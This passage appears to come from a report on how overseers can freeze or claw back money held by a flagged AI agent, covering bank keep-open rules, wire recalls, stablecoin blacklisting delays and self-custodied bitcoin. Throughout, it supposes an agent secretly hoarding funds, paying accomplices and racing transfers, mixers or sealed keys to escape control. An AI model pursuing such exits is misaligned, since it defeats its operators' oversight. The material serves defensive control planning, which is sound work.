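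Since 2021, the U.S. Code's *Safe harbor with respect to keep open directives* has also protected banks that follow such a request from liability under the anti-money-laundering rules for keeping the account open. A federal agency must notify FinCEN before making the request, and a state or local agency needs FinCEN's agreement. The request must have an end date. The bank can refuse it, but if it agrees, it must keep reporting suspicious transactions. NCUA (2021), the regulator of American credit unions, wrote in answers for financial institutions that a bank should not face criticism solely for keeping the account open or for closing it (quoted in Money Laundering News' *SARs Do Not Need to Be Filed At the First Sign*).

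A keep-open request preserves the evidence that a freeze would cut off, because the agent carries on spending as before, but it doesn't stop money from leaving the account. Investigators who want to be able to freeze the money during those six months have to arrange that separately, by agreeing with the bank which payments it will hold and whom it will call. Only law enforcement can make a request under these rules, but the company that runs an agent can reach a similar understanding with its bank about accounts in the company's own name.

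The British and American rules were written to deal with criminals, but both support letting investigators wait for months when they have a reason to wait and can find the money. Neither system lets them wait indefinitely without justifying the delay again.

### After a payment has left

Overseers who don't notice a payment in time may still get it back, but the sender's right to recall a bank transfer ends early. The New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025) gives the state's rule for wires, the bank-to-bank transfers that companies use for large sums. The sender can cancel a wire if the notice gives the bank a reasonable opportunity to act before it accepts the order. Once the recipient's bank has accepted the order, cancellation works only if someone sent the wire without authority or the sender mistakenly paid twice, paid the wrong recipient or paid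 too much. Even then, the recipient's bank has to agree unless the transfer system's rules let the sender cancel without its consent.

An exit may not fit any of these exceptions. If a company gave its agent permission to make payments, and the agent deliberately wired $80,000 to an account it chose, the company may struggle to show that the payment was unauthorised or a mistake. The company has a stronger case if the agent used a login that nobody gave it. A sender who requests a recall normally also has to cover the bank's losses and legal fees from the attempt, which helps explain why the FBI tells victims to arrange a letter of indemnity, a promise to cover such losses, when they make the request.

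The other way to recover a payment is to freeze it in the account where it arrives. The FBI set up its Recovery Asset Team in 2018 to do this for fraud victims. The team contacts the receiving bank and, if it learns that the money has moved on, asks the next bank for a freeze as well. The FBI reports these results for 2025, with the attempted theft for payments abroad found by subtracting the domestic figure from the total:

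| Destination of the payment | Incidents | Attempted theft | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| Abroad | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |
| Total | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% |

These results are impressive because in each case the money had already left the victim's account. But the 58% is a share of dollars, not of cases, so a few large successes can raise it a lot. The share also varied widely between groups of victims. It was 50% for people aged 60 and over, and it ranged from 31% to 100% for companies and public bodies in critical sectors, depending on the sector.

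The team also handles only a small part of reported fraud. The FBI received just over a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, so the team's cases made up less than 0.4% of complaints and about 6% of losses. The FBI started the procedure in the team's cases because they met its criteria, and the money lost in the other cases may have been harder to recover.

These cases differ from that of a flagged agent mainly because they all began with a victim who noticed a loss, wanted the money back and could describe the fraud. When an agent pays an accomplice out of its own earnings, nobody has lost anything, so nobody complains. Overseers have to notice the payment themselves and then explain to a bank why it should freeze the account of a recipient who may have done nothing wrong. The 58% is therefore probably too optimistic for an agent's payments. Even if it did apply, overseers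 who relied on it alone would have a window of less than two days, using the figures from the earlier $500,000 example.

#### What a few hours can change

FinCEN (2026) says it is most likely to stop or recover a fraudulent wire sent abroad if someone reports it to law enforcement within 72 hours. A request has to pass from the victim or bank to law enforcement, then to FinCEN, and then to the financial intelligence unit in the receiving country, which acts under its own laws. FinCEN gives no success rate by hour or day, so overseers can't tell from its advice how much the chance of recovery falls in the first few hours, and they should not assume they can safely wait three days.

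Freezing money abroad does not guarantee its return. From 20 January 2025 to April 2026, FinCEN's programme stopped $268.2 million and recovered $157.3 million. Some of the difference may still be on its way back to victims, but overseers who count on a clawback should allow for recovering less than was frozen.

Two FBI cases show that preparation can matter as much as speed. In March 2025, the team froze an account that had received more than $1.3 million from a Missouri house buyer. The next month, a city government office in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. Because the receiving bank already knew about the fraud, it contacted the sending bank to check the instructions, and the sending bank recalled the wire. Overseers can get some of this benefit by telling a bank in advance which accounts a flagged agent is likely to pay.

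The fraudsters in these cases were also slow. In August 2025, home buyers sent more than $449,000 to a fraudulent account, and their lawyers contacted the receiving bank without success. When the FBI's team asked for a freeze, the full amount was still there. An agent has no reason to wait, because it can send the money on as soon as it arrives. It can also split the money. The FBI reports that criminals who take over a bank account may make 50 or more transfers at once to accounts at several banks, and each bank then needs its own freeze request.

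#### Payments that are final in seconds

Instant payment networks leave little time to recall a payment. A transfer over FedNow, the US Federal Reserve's instant network, normally arrives within seconds at any hour, and the sender cannot revoke it once it has gone through. Britain's Faster Payments is similarly fast.

Once a payment is final, the sender has no right to pull it back, but the bank holding the money may still be able to freeze it. The agent can avoid a freeze by moving the money again first. If it controls accounts at four banks and each transfer takes ten seconds, it can move the money from the first bank to the fourth in half a minute. The well-prepared team in the earlier example needed 37 minutes to get a freeze in place, so it would be calling a bank that no longer had the money. To trace it, the team would have to find out from each bank in turn where the money went next.

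A bank can prevent this more easily than it can recover the money afterwards. It can turn off instant payments for the agent's login, limit them to payees the company has approved, or hold the first payment to any new payee for a day. A 24-hour hold gives even the unprepared team, which needed more than four hours, enough time to respond.

### When the agent earned the money lawfully

Most of these powers depend on suspected crime, and an agent may not have committed one. Suppose it earned $200,000 by selling translations to satisfied customers and put the money in an account its operator had not assigned to it. It broke the operator's rules, but that alone does not make the money the proceeds of crime. A British bank would have no suspicion of money laundering to report, and the police would struggle to show the link to unlawful conduct that forfeiture requires. The FBI's team helps people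 who were deceived into sending money, but these customers got the translations they paid for.

Overseers should not call money criminal to get it frozen when they have no reason to think it is. That would mislead the bank and the police, and the freeze would probably fail once someone asked what the crime was.

The objection is weak if the account belongs to the operator, because a company can stop its own payments for any reason. It should set up the controls for doing so in advance. If the agent has its own login, the company can block it without locking out payroll staff. The company can also require a second person to approve new payees and set a daily limit low enough that the agent cannot empty the account overnight. It can ask the online marketplaces where the agent sells to pay earnings only into company accounts, which makes it harder for the agent to build up a balance elsewhere.

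If the account belongs to someone else, the bank may still be able to suspend it under its contract with that customer. Banks commonly reserve the right to do this if the customer gave false information or let somebody else use the account, and a person who gave an AI agent their login may well have broken such a term. But the grounds vary between contracts, and only the bank can use them, so overseers can only send it evidence and ask it to act. The bank also has to consider that the customer may have a claim against it if it blocks a lawful payment without good grounds.

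The remaining case is lawful money in the account of a person who refuses to cooperate, at a bank that sees no breach of its terms. Overseers may be unable to freeze it. Denton's proposal for powers aimed specifically at agents might cover this case, but the British consent procedure and the American guidance do not. Overseers should treat such a balance as within reach only if someone who can freeze it has a legal basis for doing so and is willing to.

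### When to keep watching and when to stop

Overseers can defensibly watch an agent for weeks when the account belongs to the operator or someone cooperating with them, and the bank has agreed in advance which events will trigger a freeze. Any payment large enough to matter should also take longer to leave the account than the bank takes to respond, including at night and on public holidays. Under these conditions, an attempt to move money out is likely to fail and will give the overseers useful evidence of the agent's goals.

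If the bank responds reliably only in office hours, overseers can watch the agent without restricting its payments from Monday to Friday, then restrict them over the weekend. They might also have only a few days to watch if the agent can make moderate payments to people they have not identified, because each payment may fund something that a later freeze cannot stop. In both cases, a payment limit or a list of approved payees could give them more time.

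Watching for even one more day is hard to defend if the agent can send unlimited instant payments to a cryptocurrency exchange that has already approved its account. Transferring the money and buying bitcoin each take seconds, and if the exchange does not delay withdrawals, the agent can send the coins to an address it controls soon afterwards. The overseers may get only one alert before the money is out of reach. Another day of watching is also hard to defend if they don't know whose account the agent is using, or if the only person who can instruct the bank is helping the agent.

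Blocking payments to the exchange usually solves the problem without freezing the rest of the account. If the overseers worry that a complete block would alert the agent, they can limit the payments instead. With the figures from the earlier example and a bank that would catch 19 in 20 attempts to move the rest of the money, a limit of $1,000 a day leaves a window of 12 days, even if the agent turns the full $1,000 into bitcoin every day.

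## Stablecoins whose issuers can block an address

When an agent converts its bank balance into a stablecoin, the bank no longer holds the money, but the company that issued the token can usually still freeze it. The two largest dollar stablecoins are USDT, issued by Tether, and USDC, issued by Circle. Either company can block an address from sending its token, even if only the agent has the private key. The money can therefore be frozen as long as it stays in the stablecoin and the issuer is willing to act. Because the agent can quickly exchange the token for a coin that has no issuer, a delay of a few hours can matter more than it would at a bank.

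### How blacklisting works

An issuer *blacklists* an address by using the token's software to stop that address from sending the token. Tether, which issues USDT, usually begins this process after a request from law enforcement, a match with a sanctions list, or an alert from its own monitoring for fraud and theft, according to *USDT Freeze 2026* (2026), a guide from the blockchain security company BlockSec.

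Tether then decides whether to act, and it doesn't need a court order. Its terms let it freeze tokens when the law requires it or when Tether, "in its sole discretion", thinks it prudent, according to *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025*, a comparison of the two issuers by AMLBot, which sells tools for checking crypto addresses.

Tether controls the software behind its stablecoin, USDT, through a multi-signature wallet, which carries out an instruction only after more than one person has approved it. On Tron, the blockchain where most USDT moves, one signer submits the address to be blocked and a second confirms it. The confirmation triggers the transaction that blacklists the address, and the software then rejects any attempt to send USDT from it. Anyone can see both steps on the blockchain. BlockSec and AMLBot both document several signers, and Tether has confirmed that it requires several approvals,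 although Bitquery's *The Tether Freeze Regime*, an analysis of every USDT freeze on Ethereum and Tron up to 12 August 2026, attributes the power to a single key.

A blacklisted address can still receive USDT. It can also send any other token it holds, because the blacklist is part of USDT's own software. If an agent keeps $300,000 in USDT and $200,000 in ether at the same address, the freeze covers only the USDT.

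Bitquery found that people had paid $918 million into addresses that Tether had already frozen. The sender's wallet shows such a payment as confirmed, and nothing warns the sender that the recipient cannot spend it. If an agent sells to the public, a freeze by Tether would trap its new income as well as its savings, and customers might pay for work the agent can no longer deliver. A blacklisted address can neither send nor receive USDC, so a payment made after the freeze fails and the customer keeps the money.

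The issuer also has to blacklist each address separately, including any address the agent moved its tokens to before the freeze. *CeFi vs. DeFi* (2021) describes a harder case, in which the holder has put the tokens into a pool shared with other users. Blacklisting the holder's own address then does not freeze those tokens, and blacklisting the pool would freeze the USDT of everyone in it. Overseers who plan to rely on an issuer therefore have to keep track of where the tokens are, since a complete list of the agent's addresses may be out of date within a day.

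### Destroying and reissuing tokens

A freeze leaves the tokens where they are, but Tether can also destroy the balance of a blacklisted address and issue the same number of new tokens to someone else. This is the closest a stablecoin comes to clawback. If an agent sent $80,000 in USDT to an accomplice who hadn't yet moved it, Tether could freeze the accomplice's address, destroy the tokens and issue $80,000 in new ones to the agent's operator.

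When Tether destroys tokens on Ethereum and issues replacements, the new tokens go first to Tether's own wallet and reach the rightful owner only through a separate transfer, according to BlockSec. Tether can freeze tokens without a court order, but BlockSec reports that it typically needs one to destroy them and reissue them to a government. Circle has no procedure for destroying and reissuing tokens, according to AMLBot, so frozen USDC stays at the blocked address until Circle has legal approval to release it.

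Tether says it has frozen more than $7 billion in USDT and reissued $1.28 billion to law enforcement and victims, or about 18 cents for every dollar frozen. The Turkish crypto news site COINTURK reported these totals in late November 2026 in *Tether, dondurulan USDT'lerin 1,28 milyar dolarını yeniden ihraç etti*.

The first total is consistent with outside evidence. Bitquery calculated that addresses held $5.85 billion when Tether froze them, and The Paypers reports that Tether froze more than $1.5 billion after the Binance theft in October. The second total is harder to check. Bitquery counted $1.43 billion in tokens destroyed by mid-August, more than Tether says it had reissued by November, so some owners seem to be still waiting for replacements. Until Tether replaces a destroyed token, the dollars behind it stay in Tether's reserves.

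Recovery can take years and cost a large part of the money. Torpey (2026), in *Stablecoin Giant Tether Reportedly Sought a 20% Cut to Return Stolen Crypto*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation into the case of Bittok, a Singapore company whose exchange lost $50 million to hackers in June 2020. Tether froze some of the stolen USDT, but Bittok has still not received it. A lawyer for Tether told the company that had acquired Bittok about a 20% "reissuance fee". Bloomberg did not report that Bittok paid the fee or that 20% is official policy, but people involved in other recoveries described the same kind of fee and repayment in instalments. Tether says the fees help cover its legal costs. Its chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, told Bloomberg that in civil cases the company reissues tokens in steps because other claimants may appear, and that no law guides it.

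Overseers should therefore give reissue little weight when they set a deadline. If they let $500,000 go expecting to recover it, they might get $400,000 back after several years, and only if Tether froze the tokens before the recipient exchanged them. The freeze matters more for keeping money out of an agent's hands, and it has to happen before any reissue.

### The gap between submitting a freeze and its taking effect

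The need for a second signature creates a delay during which the holder can still move the tokens. AMLBot's *Tether Freeze Gap Becomes Laundering Loophole for Criminals* (2025) examined this delay on Ethereum and Tron. Its investigators used public transaction records to measure how long each freeze took to take effect and to look for USDT that left the address in the meantime. In their main example, the delay lasted 44 minutes. They found that holders had moved a total of about $78 million during such delays since 2017.

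Tether confirmed the delay. It said that several people have to approve a freeze so that nobody can order one alone, and that it accepts the delay to protect a system worth more than $100 billion from abuse. It added that it had already frozen or reissued more than $2.7 billion.

The reply justifies requiring several signers, since otherwise a single dishonest or hacked employee could block anyone's money. It is less convincing as a defence of a 44-minute wait, because two people on call could approve an urgent freeze within a few minutes. Shared control also doesn't require the first approval to be public before the second is ready.

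BlockSec later measured the same gap with more data, covering all 8,310 freeze proposals that Tether carried out between November 2017 and February 2026. In 449 cases, holders moved funds before the freeze took effect, for a total of $215.5 million. The largest transfer took $37.3 million out of a Tron address in under four minutes. The fastest began three seconds after the proposal appeared, too soon for a person to have read it and reacted, so either software was monitoring for the proposal or the transfer was already on its way.

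Among the holders who escaped, the median time from the proposal to the first transfer was 77 minutes. Each of those transfers went through before the freeze took effect, so in half of these cases the gap between proposal and freeze was at least 77 minutes, much longer than in AMLBot's example. These freezes were probably among the slower ones, because a longer gap gives the holder more time to notice the proposal.

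The procedure does not seem to have changed in a way that closes the gap. BlockSec's records for 25 July 2026 include three freezes that took effect after the holders had moved the money.

Holders moved money during the gap in only about one case in 19, but most of them were probably not watching for a proposal. A program can check the blockchain every few seconds, and the proposal would then tip it off even if everyone at Tether kept quiet. Overseers should count the whole gap as part of their response time and assume that a capable agent will start moving its money as soon as the gap begins.

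A longer delay usually comes before anyone proposes a freeze. Bitquery grouped frozen addresses by the time between their first incoming payment and the freeze, and calculated how much of the money they had received was already gone:

| Time from first payment to freeze | Already gone, Ethereum | Already gone, Tron |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 41.0% | 71.9% |
| 8–30 days | 71.9% | 82.1% |
| 31–180 days | 71.7% | 94.8% |
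| More than 180 days | 88.3% | 99.2% |

Bitquery concludes that Tether's success depends almost entirely on its speed. The figures don't quite establish that, because an address in use for six months has had longer to spend money in ordinary ways, and Bitquery acknowledges that its figures include such spending. Overseers can still learn from them that the balance an agent holds on the day it is flagged may be only a small part of what has passed through its address, and that a freeze can cover only what is left.

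### Whether the issuer will act

Tether and Circle have similar technical powers, but Tether often freezes tokens early in an investigation, while Circle generally waits for a court order, a sanctions listing or another legal instruction. According to AMLBot, by October 2025 Tether had blacklisted 7,268 addresses holding $3.29 billion, and Circle had blacklisted 372 holding $109 million.

On 1 April 2026, attackers emptied the vaults of Drift Protocol, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, in under 20 minutes, The Defiant reports. They converted the proceeds to Circle's USDC, moved them to Ethereum through Circle's transfer service and exchanged them for ether, which Circle cannot freeze. The transfers to Ethereum took several hours and totalled about $230 million in USDC, according to PYMNTS's *Circle CEO Defends Company's Response to Stablecoin Hacks* (2026).

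ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator who traces stolen cryptocurrency, complained that Circle had not tried to freeze the money even though it was moving during American business hours, COINTURK NEWS reported. Many of Drift's customers also blamed Circle. After the theft of $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025, ZachXBT had also accused Circle of taking more than 24 hours to blacklist an address linked to the hackers. Tether had frozen USDT linked to the theft within hours, according to DL News.

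Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, replied that the company freezes wallets only at the direction of law enforcement or the courts. Fortune (2026) reported him as saying that a private company would create a "moral quandary" by freezing its users' money at its own discretion. In Circle's published defence, *When Open Systems Are Tested* (2026), its chief strategy officer, Dante Disparte, argued that Circle freezes USDC because the law requires it to, not because it has decided to take someone's assets. Okoth (2026), in *Circle Explains Why It Didn’t Freeze Stolen USDC*, adds that Circle blames slow legal procedures and wants clearer rules for acting quickly.

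Circle's argument is strong when two parties claim the same money, because an issuer that acts on an accusation may freeze the wrong party's savings. It is weaker when a theft is already public and a short hold would allow time to get an order. Critics can also point out that Circle's terms give it some discretion. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026), a paper on emergency powers in blockchain systems, notes that the USDC terms reserve the ability to freeze tokens at "Blocked Addresses". But a contractual power doesn't remove the risk of a lawsuit, and some commentators thought Circle would have faced one if it had frozen funds after the Drift theft without an order or a request from law enforcement.

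Overseers need to predict what Circle will do if they report an agent on a Saturday night, which they can do without settling that dispute. Circle says it will wait for a legal instruction. This is a serious limitation because, as Wu found, agents do most of their business in USDC.

A freeze may save very little of the stolen money. In September 2026, thieves who had stolen from the exchange Bitget swapped most of the money before a freeze caught about $318,000.

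#### Tether's exceptions

Tether's reputation for freezing funds quickly comes mainly from large, widely known thefts. Its record is less consistent when the evidence is older or the person asking has no official standing. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) tracked an address belonging to Huione, a Cambodian financial group that the US Treasury named as a money-laundering concern in May 2025. The address later sent at least $1.4 billion in USDT within weeks. Tether did not freeze it, although analysis tools that Tether uses had already identified the owner. Jonathan Reiter, who runs the tracing firm ChainArgos, told ICIJ that Tether had no legal obligation to block the money.

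Tether would not discuss the address, but it told ICIJ that, in general, freezing wallets too early in an investigation "can impede evidence collection" and make criminal networks harder to dismantle. Overseers can make the same argument for continuing to watch a flagged agent. It has merit while the money stays put or moves between addresses that Tether can still freeze. At Huione the money kept flowing out, some of it from the group's other addresses to customer accounts at large exchanges, so waiting, whatever evidence it produced, let large sums get away.

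In a case from the same investigation, Kamlesh Mungekar, who had lost his savings to a scam, emailed Tether's customer support and begged it to freeze the money. Tether answered that it was "not in a position to determine the validity of these transfers". A company that reports its own agent could easily get the same reply. Tether does sometimes help private people directly, though. AMLBot reports that in July 2025 Tether froze $85,877 in the wallet of a user who had reported a hack. A request from the wallet's owner may therefore have a better chance than one about somebody else's wallet.

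A freeze is far more dependable when it follows an official instruction. Bitquery found that Tether had frozen all 180 addresses on Ethereum and Tron that appear on the US government's published sanctions list. Bitquery could not reliably measure how long each freeze took, so the result is evidence that Tether complies, but little evidence of how quickly. The result also fits the main complaint in a September 2026 report by Democratic investigators in the US Senate. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *US senator seeks probes into Tether over Iran wallets*, the investigators found that Tether had left strongly suspicious wallets alone when it had no sanctions or seizure notice. Tether's statement on the day of the report did not directly address this complaint.

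Overseers are therefore more likely to get tokens frozen if they involve the police or another authority before they need a freeze. But if the agent earned its tokens lawfully, the authority may have no grounds to request one, just as it may have no grounds to freeze lawful money in a bank. The issuer may also not know who the operator is. Tether, for example, checks the customers who buy tokens directly from it but does not assess everyone who holds them later.

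#### What American law requires

The GENIUS Act, a 2025 US stablecoin law, requires issuers to be technically able to freeze, destroy or otherwise restrict tokens to comply with law enforcement directives, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. Issuers that operate in the United States must also follow federal anti-money-laundering rules. BlockSec reads Hong Kong's licensing rules, in force since August 2025, as implying a similar ability to block sanctioned addresses.

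The Act requires covered issuers to be able to freeze their tokens, a power that a new stablecoin could otherwise leave out. This helps a private company less, because the company still has to persuade law enforcement or a court to order the freeze. The response time includes the hours this takes, even if the issuer obeys at once. Overseers who expect to need an order can prepare the evidence in advance, including the agent's addresses, proof of who owns the tokens and a record of how the agent obtained them.

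### Freezing the wrong holder

An issuer can lift a freeze with one transaction, but it may take a long time to decide to do so. BlockSec found that Tether blacklisted 4,163 addresses in 2025 and released 150 of them (3.6%) by the end of the year, after a median of 18.2 days. Bitquery found that over the whole history of USDT, Tether had released 1,303 of 11,045 addresses, after a median of 49 days on Tron and 386 days on Ethereum. The two results are compatible because BlockSec's count leaves out any wait that ran into 2026.

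Many of the freezes may have been mistakes, but the number of releases doesn't show how many. Bitquery regards the released holders as people caught by mistake, since companies that label blockchain addresses had flagged only four of the 1,303 as illicit. But the same companies had flagged fewer than 6% of the addresses that remain frozen, so the lack of a flag is weak evidence of innocence. AMLBot also links some large releases in late 2024 to the return of money to victims.

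In April 2025, Tether froze about $44.7 million in USDT at the request of Bulgarian police. Riverstone Consultancy, a Texas company, sued for damages or the release of the money. It argues that Tether did not follow the formal international procedures that Bulgaria's judicial-assistance rules require, and that the freeze stopped it from making legitimate investments. The disputed freeze of 16 business wallets in March 2026 could also have done damage well beyond the frozen balances.

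The Mondaq commentary describes what a holder has to do after a wrongful freeze. The issuer often doesn't know why the authorities asked for the freeze and refers the holder back to them. The authorities then want documents from the time that show how and why the holder got the money, so in practice the holder has to prove its innocence. People who represent such holders wrote the commentary and have an interest in stressing the difficulty, but the long waits Bitquery reports support their account.

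These delays affect whether overseers who have no time to watch should freeze. In the earlier example, freezing a $500,000 holding was the better choice when a mistaken freeze would do $125,000 of damage, but had no advantage at $250,000. A business that cannot use half a million dollars for a year could well lose more than that. Overseers can reduce the risk by collecting invoices and payment records while they watch. If the agent turns out to be harmless, the same records will help its operator get the freeze lifted.

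### How long the power to freeze lets overseers watch

The earlier model can show how much the issuer's speed matters if the same agent now holds $500,000 in a stablecoin from one of two issuers. The first issuer freezes an address 64 minutes after an exit begins. This allows 20 minutes for a prepared team to notice the exit, decide and make the request, and 44 minutes for the issuer's signatures. The assumption is generous because it leaves the issuer no time to consider the request. The second issuer waits for a legal order, and its freeze takes effect after 24 hours. As before, exit times vary around an average, and many exits are much quicker than that.

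| Average exit time | Window if the freeze takes 64 minutes | Window if the freeze takes 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | none | none |
| 12 hours | 18 days | none |
| 7 days | 44 days | 13 days |

If the agent can convert its tokens in about an hour, neither issuer acts fast enough to justify watching it for even a day. With either issuer, the operator can gain time by leaving the tokens with a custodian that delays large withdrawals, or by requiring a second person to approve any exchange into another coin. A custodian can also refuse a transfer itself, which leaves the issuer as a backup.

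All of these windows assume that the issuer agrees to block the address. If there is a one-in-five chance that it refuses, the 18-day window shrinks to 6 days, because the exit succeeds whenever the issuer refuses. If refusal is as likely as agreement, at least half of all exits would succeed, so the window is zero however slowly the agent converts its tokens.

Overseers can therefore justify watching an agent's stablecoins for several weeks if the issuer, or an authority it obeys, has confirmed that it will freeze them when a particular event occurs, and if the freeze would take effect before the agent could exchange them. Without that confirmation, overseers should restrict conversion on the first day. If they cannot, they should plan as though the agent already held the coin it could buy.

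## Cryptocurrency that no issuer can freeze

If an agent exchanges its stablecoins for bitcoin or ether, no company can block its address. Overseers can still stop the coins from moving if they or someone who will cooperate with them controls the private key. Overseers may therefore have much more time to watch one agent than another with the same amount of bitcoin, depending on who controls each agent's key.

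### Why nobody can block an address

Thousands of computers each keep a copy of Bitcoin's ledger, and no central office records who owns what. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that owning a bitcoin means being the recipient in a correctly signed message on that ledger. To spend the coin, the owner signs a new message with their private key. The computers check that the signature is valid, but they cannot check who made it or whether the signer was a person or a program.

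Miners, who add new blocks of transactions to the ledger, can leave out a payment, but this usually only delays it. Bitcoin gets a new block about every ten minutes. If miners with 70% of the network's computing power ignored an agent's payment, another miner would still include it after about 33 minutes on average. To freeze the agent's address, the majority would also have to reject any block that contained a payment from it. Marino and Juels note that halting transactions requires control of most of a network, which is hard to achieve. Ethereum, the network on which ether runs, now uses validators instead of miners, but a single validator that refuses a payment also usually only delays it.

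### One coin, three arrangements

If an agent keeps its bitcoin at an exchange, the exchange holds the key, so overseers can treat it much like a bank. The bitcoin leaves the exchange's control when the agent withdraws it to an address that the agent controls. Overseers need to know whose name is on the account, how quickly the exchange responds at night and whether it will refuse such a withdrawal. If it would stop 19 attempts in 20, a $500,000 balance has the same 23-day window as it would at an equally reliable bank.

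**The operator can still reach the key.** A company might keep the key on its own server, which signs payments when the agent asks. The company can then stop every payment by turning off the signing service, provided the agent has never read the key.

If the agent also has a copy of the key, either it or the company can move the coins, and the first confirmed transfer wins. The company can sign a transfer of the whole balance in advance and have software send it as soon as the agent tries to move anything. While the agent's payment waits for a block, the company can offer miners a higher fee to process its own first, but the agent can raise its fee as well. Even if the company won half of these races, the window would be zero on the earlier figures.

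The company should therefore move the coins before it keeps watching. This takes minutes and needs nobody's permission. It could leave $20,000 at the old address and see what the agent does with it. Even if the agent could always get away with the $20,000, the company could watch for 25 days at a 2% daily chance of an exit, provided the agent's behaviour stayed as informative as before.

A multi-signature wallet can prevent the race. If every payment needs one signature from the agent and another from the company, the company can freeze the bitcoin by declining to sign. Marino and Juels recommend research into such wallets, along with limits on how much money agents receive and spend. They also warn that an agent might deceive people into approving payments without checking them. Someone who has to approve 50 payments a day may be easy to deceive.

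**Only the agent can use the key.** The agent may have created the key on a rented server that the agent's operator cannot access. It may also run inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor designed to keep its contents secret even from the machine's owner. Marino and Juels describe a service that already lets developers run agents this way on a decentralised network. Nobody else can then refuse a transfer or freeze or recover the holding, as with the coins that escaped in the Binance theft.

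| Who can use the key | How overseers can stop a transfer | Window for $500,000 in bitcoin |
|---|---|---|
| A custodian | Ask the custodian to refuse it | 23 days if it stops 19 attempts in 20 |
| The operator and the agent | Move the coins first | None until the operator moves them |
| Only the agent | They cannot | No deadline for freezing, because that power has gone |

The blockchain shows the address and the balance but not who has the key, so all three holdings can look the same from outside. Overseers have to tell them apart using the operator's records, such as a log of whether the agent ever opened the file containing the key. If the records are incomplete, overseers should assume the agent opened the file.

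### Finding the key

Overseers who cannot block an address can still take the coins if they find the key. When a company runs the agent, the best place to look is the company's own servers. The agent has to keep the key somewhere it can find it again, perhaps in a file or in its notes, and if it created the key by running code, the log of that run may contain a copy. The company can decide on its own to search, and the search might take an hour. The main danger to others is that the company, in shutting the agent down, wipes the server before copying its contents. That may destroy the only copy of the key, and then nobody can use the coins, including any customers who own them.

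If the key is on someone else's machine, the police usually need a warrant and some idea of where to look. Two American cases show how much the time this takes can vary.

In May 2021, the fuel company Colonial Pipeline paid about 75 bitcoin to hackers who had forced it to shut down part of its network. A month later, the US Department of Justice announced that it had seized 63.7 of them, worth about $2.3 million. Investigators had followed the payment through several transfers on the public ledger to an address for which the FBI had the private key. A judge authorised the seizure on the day of the announcement, so the court did not cause the month's delay. The Business Standard's *US seizes $2.3 mln in bitcoin paid to Colonial Pipeline hackers* reported that it was unclear how the FBI had got the key.

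The Bitfinex recovery took far longer. A hacker stole 119,754 bitcoin from the exchange in 2016. According to the IRS's *Two arrested for alleged conspiracy to launder $4.5 billion in stolen cryptocurrency* (2022), about 25,000 left the receiving wallet over the next five years and more than 94,000 stayed. Agents searched a suspect's online accounts under court warrants, found files containing the private keys, and used the keys to seize the remaining coins in 2022.

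The authorities recovered most of the bitcoin in both cases, about 85% of Colonial's payment and 79% of what was stolen from Bitfinex. The Bitfinex coins also rose in value during the delay, from $71 million at the time of the theft to $4.5 billion when the police made their arrests (Fortune, 2022). But the investigators could not have known in advance when, or whether, they would find a key. The Bitfinex coins were still there largely because whoever controlled them had left most of them alone for more than five years. These two cases are also a poor guide to the usual chance of success, because authorities announce successful seizures, while cases in which nobody finds the key get much less attention.

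Overseers should therefore give late recovery little weight when they set a deadline. In the earlier example, an agent that could beat the freeze in three exits out of ten had a window of 5.1 days. If overseers also had a one-in-ten chance of finding the key later, with all the money still there, the window would grow only to 6.2 days.

### Stopping the coins at an exchange

Overseers can also wait for the agent to send its coins to a business that can freeze them, such as an exchange. They can give exchanges a list of the agent's addresses in advance. If coins arrive from a listed address, the exchange decides whether to freeze the deposit, either under its own terms or because a court or the police have told it to. A prepared exchange can freeze a deposit within minutes.

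But the agent chooses whether and when the coins arrive. Marino and Juels point out that it can use an exchange with weak identity checks, or a mixer, which pools many users' coins to hide where each came from. The IRS alleged that the launderers of the Bitfinex coins opened accounts under false names, used programs to make many transfers quickly, spread deposits over several exchanges and darknet markets, and swapped bitcoin for coins that are harder to trace. An agent could do most of this without help, though a false name may not get it past a good identity check.

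Regulation helps overseers mainly when a business exchanges cryptocurrency. FinCEN's 2013 guidance treats businesses that exchange cryptocurrency as money transmitters, but not people who merely use it. As *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains, an agent that keeps its own key and pays other agents directly may therefore never deal with a business that must verify the agent's identity. FinCEN extended the rules to mixers in 2019, but this helps overseers only if the mixers' operators comply.

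Holding deposits can also hurt other people. If an exchange holds every deposit that can be traced to the agent's address, a designer whom the agent paid in bitcoin may be unable to withdraw the fee. Overseers can reduce this harm by asking the exchange to hold only deposits into accounts that the agent appears to control.

### Intervention by a network's governors

In rare cases, the people who run a network have moved coins without the holder's key. They did this on Ethereum in 2016 after a theft from The DAO. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that holds and pays out money automatically. On 17 June, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin announced in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016) that an attacker was draining the fund. The attacker had made the program pay out repeatedly within a single transaction. IEEE Spectrum put the loss at 3.6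 million ether.

The fund's own rules gave the community about 27 days to respond. Money that left the fund in this way could not move again during that time, a precaution against rapid withdrawals, as SiliconANGLE (2016) described on the day of the theft. The first plan was to freeze the ether by getting miners to reject any transaction that released it. Miners could vote for the freeze by lowering the limit on computation in each block, according to the Ethereum Foundation (2016), which supports the network's development. The freeze would take effect if the limit was at or below 4 million units at a particular block.

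Two days before the freeze was expected to start, developers found that it could harm everyone else on the network. Lange (2016), in *Security Alert*, warned that an attacker could make miners run large amounts of code without paying for it, which would slow the network and could block legitimate payments. According to Hacking Distributed (2016), the thief could not begin withdrawing the money for at least another 17 days, so the community had time to try something else.

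The Ethereum community chose a hard fork, a change that takes effect only on the computers that adopt new software. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote that neither the foundation nor any other single body could make the decision, and asked the community to decide. On 20 July, 33 days after the theft, the new software moved about 12 million ether into a contract from which the fund's investors could withdraw it. This included ether that friendly hackers had removed to keep it from the thief. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that about 85% of miners joined the fork.

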